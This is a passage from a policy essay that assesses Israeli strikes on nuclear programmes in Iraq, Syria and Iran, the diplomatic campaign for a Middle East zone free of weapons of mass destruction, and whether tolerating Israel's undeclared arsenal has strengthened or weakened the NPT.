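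Research based on Iraqi sources has undermined this view. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which used material that became available after the American invasion of 2003, concluded that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Before 1981 the nuclear effort was drifting, and Braut-Hegghammer called political support for a weapon "inconsistent at best" (quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*). Her policy brief of the same year, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, added that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain expertise for a later, uninspected reactor.

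Saddam's behaviour after the raid fits this account. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and asked him why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not. He told Jafar to build a deterrent in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the NPT, arguing that leaving would reveal his intentions and staying would teach Iraq how to deceive inspectors. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

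Those figures are good evidence of Saddam's commitment, but not of how close he came to a bomb. Without a reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and more expensive, so the raid itself made some of the growth necessary. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, mainly argues that Iraq failed to get a bomb by 1991 because it had to switch methods.

Reiter replies that Osirak would not have given Iraq a bomb by then either. Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq also hadn't finished designing a weapon by 1991, which would have been a problem whether it used plutonium or enriched uranium. But its enrichment work was making progress. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former weapons inspector David Albright estimated there would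 be enough for two by 1995. Iraq lost that chance by invading Kuwait, which led to the war and to much more intrusive inspections.

There is some evidence that Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who defected, wrote that Saddam ordered one in December 1979. But Albright, who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated, and Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar". Even if Saddam did give the order, he was keeping his best physicist in prison at the time.

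Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that the raid had mixed effects therefore seems right. It removed one possible source of plutonium, which inspectors and France would probably have controlled anyway, but the outside world lost sight of the programme. Foreign governments assumed the raid had dealt with Iraq's ambitions, and only learned how large the secret effort was after the 1991 war. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared sites through the 1980s without finding the secret work. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take the inspected reactor fuel to make a bomb.

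### Al-Kibar and the value of silence

In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. They showed a reactor vessel under construction, with tubes in its top arranged much like those in North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. One picture showed a North Korean nuclear official with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Syria had not told the IAEA about the building, which had no power lines to suggest that it would generate electricity.

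Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a suspected reactor in Syria. In his memoirs, Bush wrote that the CIA was highly confident the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a reprocessing plant. Bush said he could not justify attacking another country on that basis and proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert refused to wait, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had started up.

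Israel did not claim responsibility, and its censor let journalists report the raid only by quoting foreign media, as they did with Dimona. Bush wrote that Olmert had asked him for secrecy to avoid forcing Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to retaliate, which is similar to the reasoning behind Israel's nuclear opacity. The secrecy meant Assad could tell Syrians that the Israelis had hit an unused military building.

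Israel's silence may not have been the reason Assad did not retaliate. Syria was much weaker than Israel, and a fight would have drawn attention to a reactor that Syria was hiding in breach of its safeguards agreement. Assad still did nothing when the CIA published photographs of the reactor in April 2008, but by then seven months had passed and the immediate pressure to respond had gone. Israel admitted the raid only in March 2018, when Syria was deep in civil war and Israeli ministers wanted to warn Iran.

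Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building by the time IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

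There is no sign that Syria tried to rebuild, and the area later fell to the Islamic State group, which makes the raid look wiser in hindsight. But Syria may also have lacked the means to do so. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that countries at an early stage of a nuclear programme are the most likely to give up after an attack, because rebuilding is expensive and foreign suppliers are hard to find. Syria had depended on North Korean help, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

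After Israel's raid, the IAEA could no longer examine the Syrian reactor intact. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, complained that Israel had bombed before anyone gave his inspectors the evidence. Israel could answer that the inspectors had missed the reactor, and that a request to visit would have given Syria time to hide it.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran, by contrast, knew how to make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and had several plants and a large stock of enriched material. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer had written that Iran could make fissile material but that its leaders did not seem to agree on building a bomb, and had warned that an attack could speed up its nuclear programme.

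Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished heavy-water reactor.

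President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early American military intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at only a few months. In July the Pentagon said the delay was one to two years. These estimates depend heavily on what happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons at 25 kilograms each if Iran enriched it further. Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes far more effort than enriching it from 60 to the 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer, so a small hidden plant could do the remaining enrichment.

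Nobody outside Iran knows where this uranium is. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that before the second round of attacks, the IAEA and Western governments believed much of the stock had survived. Inspectors should check such material every month, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, but they have not seen it since June 2025.

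Before the attacks, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes. But Iran had stopped admitting inspectors to its centrifuge workshops in 2021, and it now bars them from every bombed site. Inspectors had been due to examine a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025 but cancelled when the attacks began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

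In September 2025 Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. It suspended the agreement after European governments brought back UN sanctions later that month, but President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Iran formally ended the agreement in November, after the IAEA's board demanded more information.

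The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water production plant. Something also hit a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station, which was running on inspected fuel.

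Iran reported an attack on Natanz on 21 March. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iranian missiles hit apartment buildings that weekend in the town of Dimona, roughly 10 kilometres from Israel's reactor. Israel had long treated other countries' reactors as legitimate targets, and missiles were now landing near its own, although it is not clear that Iran was aiming at the reactor.

After three months of war, the IAEA's overall assessment of Iran's nuclear programme had hardly changed, according to Shafaq News. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expected inspections to go ahead, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But inspectors did not get back into the damaged sites.

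By September the United States and Iran were exchanging fire again. The United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in one week and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The IAEA's board then voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The board had put this off since June 2025 to give Iran time to cooperate, as the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) explains.

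At the end of November 2026 the dispute over inspections was deadlocked, and inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the latest quarter. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the IAEA could not demand access while it refused to condemn the attacks. He also said Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Western governments answer that safeguards remain binding and that no technical obstacle prevents a visit.

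Iran's intentions are hard to read. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* reports that members of parliament have registered ten proposals to leave the treaty. The chairman of the national security committee said in November that parliament would act quickly once the leadership decided, which it has not. Officially Iran still renounces nuclear weapons, and Pezeshkian has cited a religious decree by Khamenei, who is now dead. In October Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran was repairing the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. That is mildly reassuring, but a government that wanted a bomb would have good reason to work elsewhere.

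### How the three cases compare

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the programme | Inspected research reactor, not yet running | Secret reactor, not yet running | Working enrichment plants and a large uranium stock |
| Delay gained | Disputed, possibly none | Apparently permanent | Early estimates ranged from months to two years; uncertain now |
| Knowledge lost | The programme went underground for a decade | Syria removed most of the evidence | Inspectors lost track of material for about ten weapons |
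| Later intent | Saddam became more determined | No known attempt to rebuild | Officially unchanged, with growing calls to leave the NPT |

The strikes seem to have worked best where a country had a single facility and needed foreign help to replace it. Bombing could not remove what Iran's engineers knew, and it probably missed much of the enriched uranium. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and in each a war or a change in outside supply also affected the outcome.

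Defenders of the strikes can fairly say that Israel remains the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East. For a government that expects an enemy to use the bomb, even a short delay may matter greatly, because the enemy's leaders may be replaced or overthrown in the meantime. But Israel and the United States went back to war with Iran eight months after the first strikes, partly to stop the same programme. If they have to keep attacking it, they will need good intelligence each time about targets that inspectors can no longer visit.

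### Can an undeclared nuclear state enforce the rules on others?

Israel says nothing about its own nuclear weapons when it attacks another country's nuclear programme, so it never has to explain why it should be allowed weapons that it denies its enemies. Its governments justify the attacks by citing the threat from enemies who have called for Israel's destruction. They can also point out that the IAEA found Syria and Iran in breach of their obligations under the NPT.

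However, the treaty does not authorise any country to enforce those duties by bombing, least of all a country that, like Israel, refuses to join. The IAEA's board is supposed to report a breach to the Security Council, which can decide what to do. Israel has little faith in this procedure, with some reason, because the Council failed to act on Syria. But Israel relies on the same treaty to keep its neighbours from getting the bomb, and the attacks give those neighbours a reason to distrust the treaty.

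The most direct harm from the attacks is to inspection. A member that declares a site tells the IAEA where it is and what it contains, and Iran accuses the agency of passing such information to the countries that bombed it. Iran has not proved this, but the June 2025 attack began a day after the IAEA board's finding, and other governments may conclude that openness makes them easier to attack. In 1981 the Security Council called the Osirak raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system.

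Opacity also limits what Israel can offer in place of force. Braut-Hegghammer argues that strikes need to be followed by efforts to address the target's fears, or the target will probably keep trying to get nuclear weapons. One of Saddam's fears was Israel's arsenal. Israel could not offer to limit or open up an arsenal that it would not discuss, and the United States could hardly make the offer on Israel's behalf because it had agreed not to discuss the arsenal either.

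## What has the campaign for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction achieved?

Israel's neighbours have tried for half a century to get it to discuss its arsenal, mainly by proposing a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons. Latin American governments agreed on such a zone in 1967. Members of a zone renounce the weapons, accept inspections, and ask the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons against them.

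Iran, then on good terms with Israel, made the first formal proposal for a zone in the Middle East. The shah called for one in 1969. In 1974 Iran put the subject on the agenda of the UN General Assembly and Egypt joined as co-sponsor, according to *Iran and Egypt co-sponsor a resolution* by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The Assembly approved Resolution 3263 on 9 December by 128 votes to none, and Israel abstained. The resolution asked every country in the region to declare immediately, "on a reciprocal basis", that it would not make, test or acquire nuclear weapons, and to join the NPT.

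Egypt also warned that it would act if Israel obtained nuclear weapons, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018). Israel had probably had them for seven years when Egypt gave this warning. Because Israel had never said so, Egypt could give the warning without having to carry it out.

In 1980 Israel stopped abstaining, and the UN General Assembly adopted Egypt's resolution on the zone without a vote for the first time. UNIDIR's *Resolution on the "Establishment of a Nuclear-weapon-free zone"* notes that Israel also submitted its own draft. Israel wanted the countries of the region to negotiate a treaty directly, as Latin American countries had. Most Arab governments did not recognise Israel, and direct negotiations would have implied recognition.

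Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, widened the proposal in April 1990 to cover chemical and biological weapons. Days earlier, Saddam Hussein had threatened to burn half of Israel with chemical weapons. Mubarak wanted every country in the region to make the same commitments and accept verification. The wider zone gave Israel more to gain, since a purely nuclear one would have disarmed only Israel. It also gave Arab governments a reason to keep chemical or biological weapons as bargaining counters. Egypt has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, citing Israel's refusal to join the NPT.

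### The bargain of 1995

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide, by majority, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States wanted it to be permanent. Egypt had reason to prefer fixed periods, because each time the treaty came up for renewal the Arab states could demand that Israel join. Under a permanent treaty, the Arab states would renounce nuclear weapons for good while Israel kept its own.

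The Arab states probably could not have stopped the treaty from being made permanent, because supporters of the extension appeared to have a majority. But the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a contested vote, which would have left a resentful minority inside a treaty that depends on its members' cooperation. The Arab states could therefore offer to let the extension pass without a vote. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution on the Middle East. The conference adopted both on 11 May 1995.

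In the resolution, the members called on every country in the region to join the NPT and accept full safeguards, and to take practical steps towards a zone free of all weapons of mass destruction. They asked the nuclear powers in particular to make "their utmost efforts" to help. An Arab draft had named Israel, but the final text named no country and set no deadline or penalty for failure.

Egypt has argued ever since that the extension and the resolution were a single deal, and that the treaty's permanence therefore depends on a promise about Israel that the resolution's sponsors have not kept. Its legal case is weak because the treaty's members attached no condition to the extension. Egypt has a better political case, since the three sponsors offered the resolution to get the Arab states to go along with the extension. Still, the Arab states gave up recurring leverage for a promise of effort,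 and they could not reverse the extension when little effort followed.

### Peace first or disarmament first?

Israel says it supports the zone in principle, but only as the last stage of a peace process. It first wants its neighbours to recognise it, end their conflicts with it and show over several years that they keep their agreements. Limits on conventional, chemical and biological weapons would come next, and limits on nuclear weapons last. Israeli leaders see the arsenal as insurance and will not exchange it for promises from governments that reject Israel's existence. They also put little trust in the NPT, since Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all hid nuclear work while members.

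Egypt wants talks on nuclear disarmament to start now. Under Israel's sequence of peace before disarmament, Israel would decide when peace was good enough and could put off disarmament indefinitely. Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and Jordan in 1994, and neither got any concession on Dimona. Egyptian diplomats also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they were enemies. They believe arms control can start before there is trust and can help to build it.

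After the Madrid peace conference of 1991, Israel and a group of Arab states, including Egypt, held talks on arms control and regional security. They made progress on modest measures, such as giving notice of military exercises. But Egypt insisted on discussing nuclear weapons, Israel refused, and the talks stopped in 1995. Iran and Iraq were not invited and Syria declined to attend, so Israel would have been discussing its arsenal without the countries it feared most.

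Israel has a strong argument for not disarming, because Iran still refuses to recognise Israel and the IAEA has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The argument is weaker as a reason not to talk, since talks would not oblige Israel to give anything up. Opacity probably explains more of Israel's reluctance to talk, because any serious negotiation would soon raise the question of what weapons each country has.

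### The conference that never met

At the 2000 review conference, NPT members called on Israel by name to join the treaty. Egypt obtained a more concrete commitment in 2010, when the review conference agreed by consensus that the UN secretary-general and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution would convene a conference on the zone in 2012 for all the countries of the region. President Obama wanted the review to succeed after the previous one collapsed in 2005, and his delegation accepted the text, but American officials then criticised it for singling out Israel.

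Israel rejected the plan at once. A Carnegie Endowment publication (2010) argued that this was a mistake, because a conference would have forced Iran, Saudi Arabia, Lebanon and Syria, which did not recognise Israel, to find a way to sit down with it. Israel could have called the meeting itself and asked its neighbours what they were prepared to do.

Finland agreed to host the conference, and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, spent a year trying to arrange it. Iran said in early November 2012 that it would attend. On 23 November the United States announced that the conference could not take place, citing conditions in the region and the lack of agreement on terms. Pillar, a former CIA official, writes that Washington obstructed it on behalf of an "infuriated" Israeli government. Conditions were bad, with a civil war in Syria and fighting between Israel and Hamas in Gaza that month. But the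 terms were the greater obstacle, because the members had agreed in 2010 that the countries of the region must arrive at them freely, which in practice meant Israel could stop the conference by not agreeing.

Israeli and Arab diplomats held five rounds of informal talks in Glion and Geneva, Switzerland, in 2013 and 2014. Israel wanted the proposed conference on the zone to cover conventional arms and regional security in general, while the Arab states wanted to limit it to weapons of mass destruction. They could not agree on an agenda, and the talks lapsed.

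At the 2015 review conference the Arab states tried to remove Israel's veto. According to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, they proposed, at Egypt's initiative, that the UN secretary-general convene the zone conference within 180 days. The review conference's president included a similar plan in her draft final document, with a deadline of 1 March 2016. Under the draft, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails*, the countries of the region were to agree on an agenda by consensus, but it seemed that the meeting could go ahead if they could not.

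The United States, Britain and Canada blocked the text. Rose Gottemoeller, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, called its language on the zone "incompatible with our long-standing policies", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Canada objected to a process that did not include Israel, 1619 Education reports. Iran's delegate, Hamid Baidinejad, accused the Americans and British of protecting "a particular non-party of the treaty".

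The three governments blamed Egypt and other Arab states for insisting on the deadline, according to Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015). Egypt must have known that Washington would probably refuse a conference Israel could not block. But it had already waited five years under terms that let Israel block one, so it had little reason to accept them again. Egypt ended up with less than before, because the American delegation declared that the 2010 mandate had expired.

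### Meeting without Israel

In December 2018 the Arab states took the proposal for a zone to the General Assembly, which decides by majority, unlike review conferences, where one or two governments can block consensus. The Assembly voted 88 to 4, with 75 abstentions, that the secretary-general should convene a week-long conference every year until the conferences produce a binding treaty. Israel and the United States voted against.

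The conference has met every year since 2019 except 2020, when the pandemic prevented it. Its 24 members are the 22 Arab League countries, plus Iran and Israel. Israel has never attended. In November 2025 the Comoros was the only other absent member, according to UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East*. The United States also stays away, although the other four recognised nuclear powers attend as observers.

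The countries that attend have agreed to decide everything by consensus, so Israel could block any treaty text by taking part. But it has reasons to stay away, because it did not consent to the process and, if it attended, would face a week of questions about Dimona that the other governments cannot make it answer while it is absent.

The members have meanwhile worked on the treaty's technical parts. At the 2025 session they discussed assurances from the nuclear powers, ways to settle disputes and a possible body to handle compliance questions. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed this work in the United Nations' *Encouraged by 'Tangible and Steady Progress', Secretary-General Assures Conference*. The work may save time if Israel ever joins. But the hardest technical problem is verifying that a country with an undeclared arsenal has given up all of it, and the members can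 do little about that while that country is absent.

Oman chaired the seventh session, held in New York from 16 to 20 November 2026. Its ambassador, Omar al-Kathiri, urged countries that had not yet taken part to join the negotiations, according to Hezbollah's television station, Al-Manar. Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, called Israel's absence the main obstacle. He said the American absence was regrettable but made no practical difference to the discussions, according to the Iranian newspaper Javan. The United States is still the country most able to persuade Israel to attend, even if the discussions can proceed without it.

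The war with Iran also divided the members who did attend. Kuwait's ambassador, Tareq al-Bannai, named Israel's nuclear opacity and the unanswered questions about Iran's programme as threats to the region. He condemned Iranian attacks on Kuwait, the other Gulf states and Jordan, Kuwait News reports. Iran's envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, blamed neighbours that had lent the attackers territory and bases, and demanded that the conference condemn the American and Israeli strikes, according to *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation*, published by the Iranian outlet ABNA. For most of the campaign's history, Arab governments could treat the zone as a question about Israel, but several of them now want safeguards against Iran almost as much as against Israel.

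### The 2026 review conference

The same war dominated the NPT review conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026. The previous two conferences had failed, in 2015 over the zone and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a short draft early and kept cutting it. By the last day, 22 May, only one paragraph was still in brackets, meaning members had not agreed on it. It included the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

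*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites. Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, so neither government had to block it in public. He said that several sections had caused difficulties, but that the wording on Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure.

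In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Mark Goodman (2026) attributed the deadlock to the dispute over Iran. He wrote that members had deadlocked over a single regional issue for the third time running, and concluded that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Egypt could hardly accept that advice, because the Middle East resolution is a regional issue that the treaty's members agreed to take on in 1995, partly in return for extending the treaty.

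Others put more of the blame on the five recognised nuclear powers. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that Iran was the primary cause, but argues that another dispute might have blocked the text anyway. The five had forced the removal of language asking them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to discuss them urgently. Russia had opposed a passage on North Korea's weapons, and South Korea and Japan were upset when it was removed. When Viet proposed a smaller agreement on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. In Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons went further and accused the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies of undermining the treaty.

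The brackets favour the narrower explanation, since Viet had already removed or softened the other disputed passages and only the paragraph on Iran remained formally open. The nuclear powers' behaviour better explains why so few governments fought to save the text. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, by Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, describes widespread indifference to the draft even among the treaty's traditional supporters. A stronger text might have given those supporters a reason to press Washington and Tehran to compromise, though probably neither would have compromised in the middle of a war.

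Egypt's foreign ministry called the outcome a missed opportunity, in a statement carried by Sada El-Balad. It said the results of earlier review conferences remained in force, above all the 1995 resolution, which it described as a central part of the deal that allowed the treaty's extension. It also called on countries outside the treaty, especially in the Middle East, to join as non-nuclear states. The statement named neither Israel nor Iran, but within the region this appeal could only refer to Israel. The abandoned draft would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Without it, Egypt had to rely on the older texts. The conference was the third in a row to fail, and the next is in 2031.

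### What the campaign has produced

Egypt and its partners have kept the subject on the diplomatic agenda and won many votes. In September 2026 the IAEA's general conference adopted Egypt's yearly resolution on safeguards in the Middle East with 112 votes in favour and none against, Sada El-Balad reports. The campaign has made much less progress towards the aims of the 1995 resolution.

| Aim in 1995 | Position in November 2026 |
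|---|---|
| Every country in the region joins the NPT | All have joined except Israel |
| Full safeguards on all nuclear sites | Israel admits inspectors only to Soreq; Iran bars them from its bombed sites |
| A verified zone free of weapons of mass destruction | Seven UN conference sessions and no treaty |
| The nuclear powers help to bring it about | Four attend the UN conference as observers; the United States stays away |

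Of the campaign's aims, only universal membership of the NPT in the region came close to success. The United Arab Emirates joined the treaty in 1995, Djibouti in 1996 and Oman in 1997, which left Israel as the only country in the region outside it. The 1995 resolution on the Middle East may have encouraged them, though none of the three was a likely nuclear power. Their accession made Israel's absence more conspicuous, but there is no sign that this changed Israeli policy.

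The campaign has had no visible effect on Dimona, partly because of US policy. The United States sponsored the 1995 resolution, but a serious effort to carry it out would have been hard to reconcile with President Clinton's later secret letter to Israel about its deterrent. Since 2012 the United States has called off one conference, blocked the mandate for another and boycotted the rest.

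## Did tolerating Israel's arsenal stabilize the Non-Proliferation Treaty or erode it?

For more than half a century, the NPT has existed alongside an Israeli arsenal that the United States, the treaty's most powerful member, refuses to discuss. Scholars disagree about whether this has helped or harmed the treaty, partly because they compare it with different alternatives. Israel's silence looks like restraint if the alternative was testing and declaring its weapons, but like a permanent exception to the rules if the alternative was joining the treaty and disarming.

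### Four tests

The simplest test is how many states have built nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Since the treaty opened for signature in 1968, only India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. No Middle Eastern country other than Israel has them.

The treaty's membership has also grown steadily. Egypt became the 115th country to ratify it in February 1981, according to *Non-Proliferation Treaty* in Hansard, the record of Britain's parliament. The treaty now has about 190 members. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

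The treaty has done less well at keeping its members in agreement. Three review conferences in a row have failed, though only the 2015 conference failed over Israel. Six months after the latest failure, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

It is harder to measure whether members think the rules are enforced fairly, because the main evidence is what governments say. Egypt has complained about Israel for decades, but it has also complained about the recognised nuclear powers. In July 2024 it accused them of "procrastination" over their duty to disarm, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

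These results do not show how much Israel's arsenal contributed to any of them. Israel's neighbours had the strongest reasons to respond to it, so their choices are better evidence.

### Why Egypt stopped

Egypt became interested in a bomb largely because of Dimona. It had started a civilian atomic programme in the mid-1950s, and when news of Dimona broke in December 1960, President Nasser threatened to match any Israeli weapon. Egypt then looked for a reactor that could make plutonium and sought Soviet and Chinese help, without success. It closed the effort by 1973, about six years after Israel assembled its first devices, which suggests that an Israeli arsenal was not enough to make Egypt arm.

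Money was one reason Egypt did not build nuclear weapons. In the late 1960s Cairo considered the estimated cost of $400 million prohibitive and seemed to be relying on the great powers for protection, according to JTA's *Egypt Has Shown No Inclination to Enter Nuclear Race, Says Monitor Correspondent*. Defeat in 1967 and a long war in Yemen had damaged the economy, as the Middle East Treaty Organization's *A WMDFZ in the Middle East* explains. Egyptian officials have also blamed restrictions by foreign suppliers, a claim Gregory examined in *Egypt's Nuclear Program* (1995). Those restrictions did make the work harder, but other countries faced similar ones and kept going. President Anwar Sadat, who took over in 1970, had another reason to stop because he wanted to move Egypt from the Soviet camp to the American one.

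Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981. It explained its decision in a statement attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 February 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt*, saying that it was about to build nuclear power stations and expected the help from industrialised members that the treaty promises. It also hoped to advance a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. In a second letter two months later, the United Nations' *Establishment of a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in the Region of the Middle East* (1981), Egypt said that the General Assembly's December 1980 resolution on the zone had encouraged it to ratify. It was the first such resolution on which Israel did not abstain.

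Neither letter mentions Israel. In its February statement, Egypt said the Middle East should "remain completely free of nuclear weapons", and in April it wrote of ensuring that such weapons "are not introduced in our region". Egypt had threatened in 1974 to respond to an Israeli bomb, and Sadat's government could write this way only because Israel had not tested or declared one. If Israel had done either, ratifying the treaty would have meant publicly accepting a permanently inferior position.

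This is the best documentary evidence that opacity, as distinct from possession, affected a neighbour's decision. It does not show that Egypt would otherwise have built a bomb, since Egypt had stopped trying eight years earlier. Promises of reactors do not fully explain Egypt's membership in the treaty either. The Stimson Center notes that Egypt gave up on nuclear power later in the 1980s and remained a member.

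Egypt's restraint has lasted. *Egypt's Nuclear Dilemma*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, reports that Israeli analysts broadly agree Egypt still follows its 1981 decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt Nuclear Overview* says that some studies have found support for a bomb among the Egyptian public and military elites, but that most experts consider an attempt unlikely.

### What Saddam wanted a bomb for

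Iraq offers the clearest evidence that Israel's arsenal encouraged a neighbour to arm, because in 2003 American forces captured recordings and transcripts of Saddam Hussein's private meetings. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) describes a meeting on 27 March 1979, shortly before he became president. Saddam told senior party officials that Iraq should ask the Soviet Union for a single nuclear weapon. He said Iraq would hold it back unless Israel attacked civilian targets, and that this would "guarantee the long war that is destructive to our enemy".

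Saddam had explained the reasoning in a speech the year before. If Arab armies advanced on Israel, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb, and without a bomb of their own they would have to stop. If Iraq could make the same threat, the two threats would cancel out and the war would stay conventional. Saddam thought the Arabs would win such a war because they had larger armies and could bear more casualties. He hoped to recover the Golan Heights and perhaps the West Bank.

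*Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) concludes that Saddam Hussein's aims in seeking a bomb were mainly offensive. He wanted one because Israel's arsenal was an obstacle to a war he wanted to start, which complicates the claim that Israel provoked him. His remarks also suggest that the arsenal was deterring him, at least from a large ground war.

The recordings are limited evidence. Saddam never worked out how he would supply an army so far from home, or why Israel would treat an attack on the Golan as a limited war. He also talked about deterring Iran and gaining prestige among Arab states, so Israel's arsenal was a major cause of his interest in a bomb but probably not the only one. Israel's opacity made no visible difference, because he assumed Israel had nuclear weapons and expected it to threaten to use them.

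### Chemical weapons as a substitute

Some Arab governments could not get nuclear weapons but could make chemical ones. *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity*, an article from George Washington University, directly blames Israel's arsenal for the spread of chemical weapons in Egypt, Syria and Iraq. The dates do not fit this claim very well. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, when Israel was only beginning to acquire nuclear ones, and Iraq built its large stockpile in the 1980s to fight Iran. MERIP's *Reversing the Middle East Nuclear Race* (1992) gives the broader explanation that governments turned to unconventional arms as they reached the limits of the conventional forces they could afford. It also mentions Egypt's withdrawal from the conflict with Israel and the fall of the shah, which left other governments uncertain about the balance of power.

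Iraq later used its chemical stockpile as a counterweight to Israel. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) points out that Saddam's April 1990 threat to burn half of Israel applied only if Israel attacked. In the 1991 war Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, none with chemical warheads, according to Golov (2017) in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*. Many Americans and Israelis credit their own governments' threats for that, but Saddam told his advisers that Israel would answer conventional missiles with conventional missiles, and that Iraq would use "the other warheads" only if Israel escalated first. He apparently believed that his chemical weapons were deterring Israel's nuclear ones. The United States was also threatening him, so we cannot tell from the records how much of his restraint was due to Israel.

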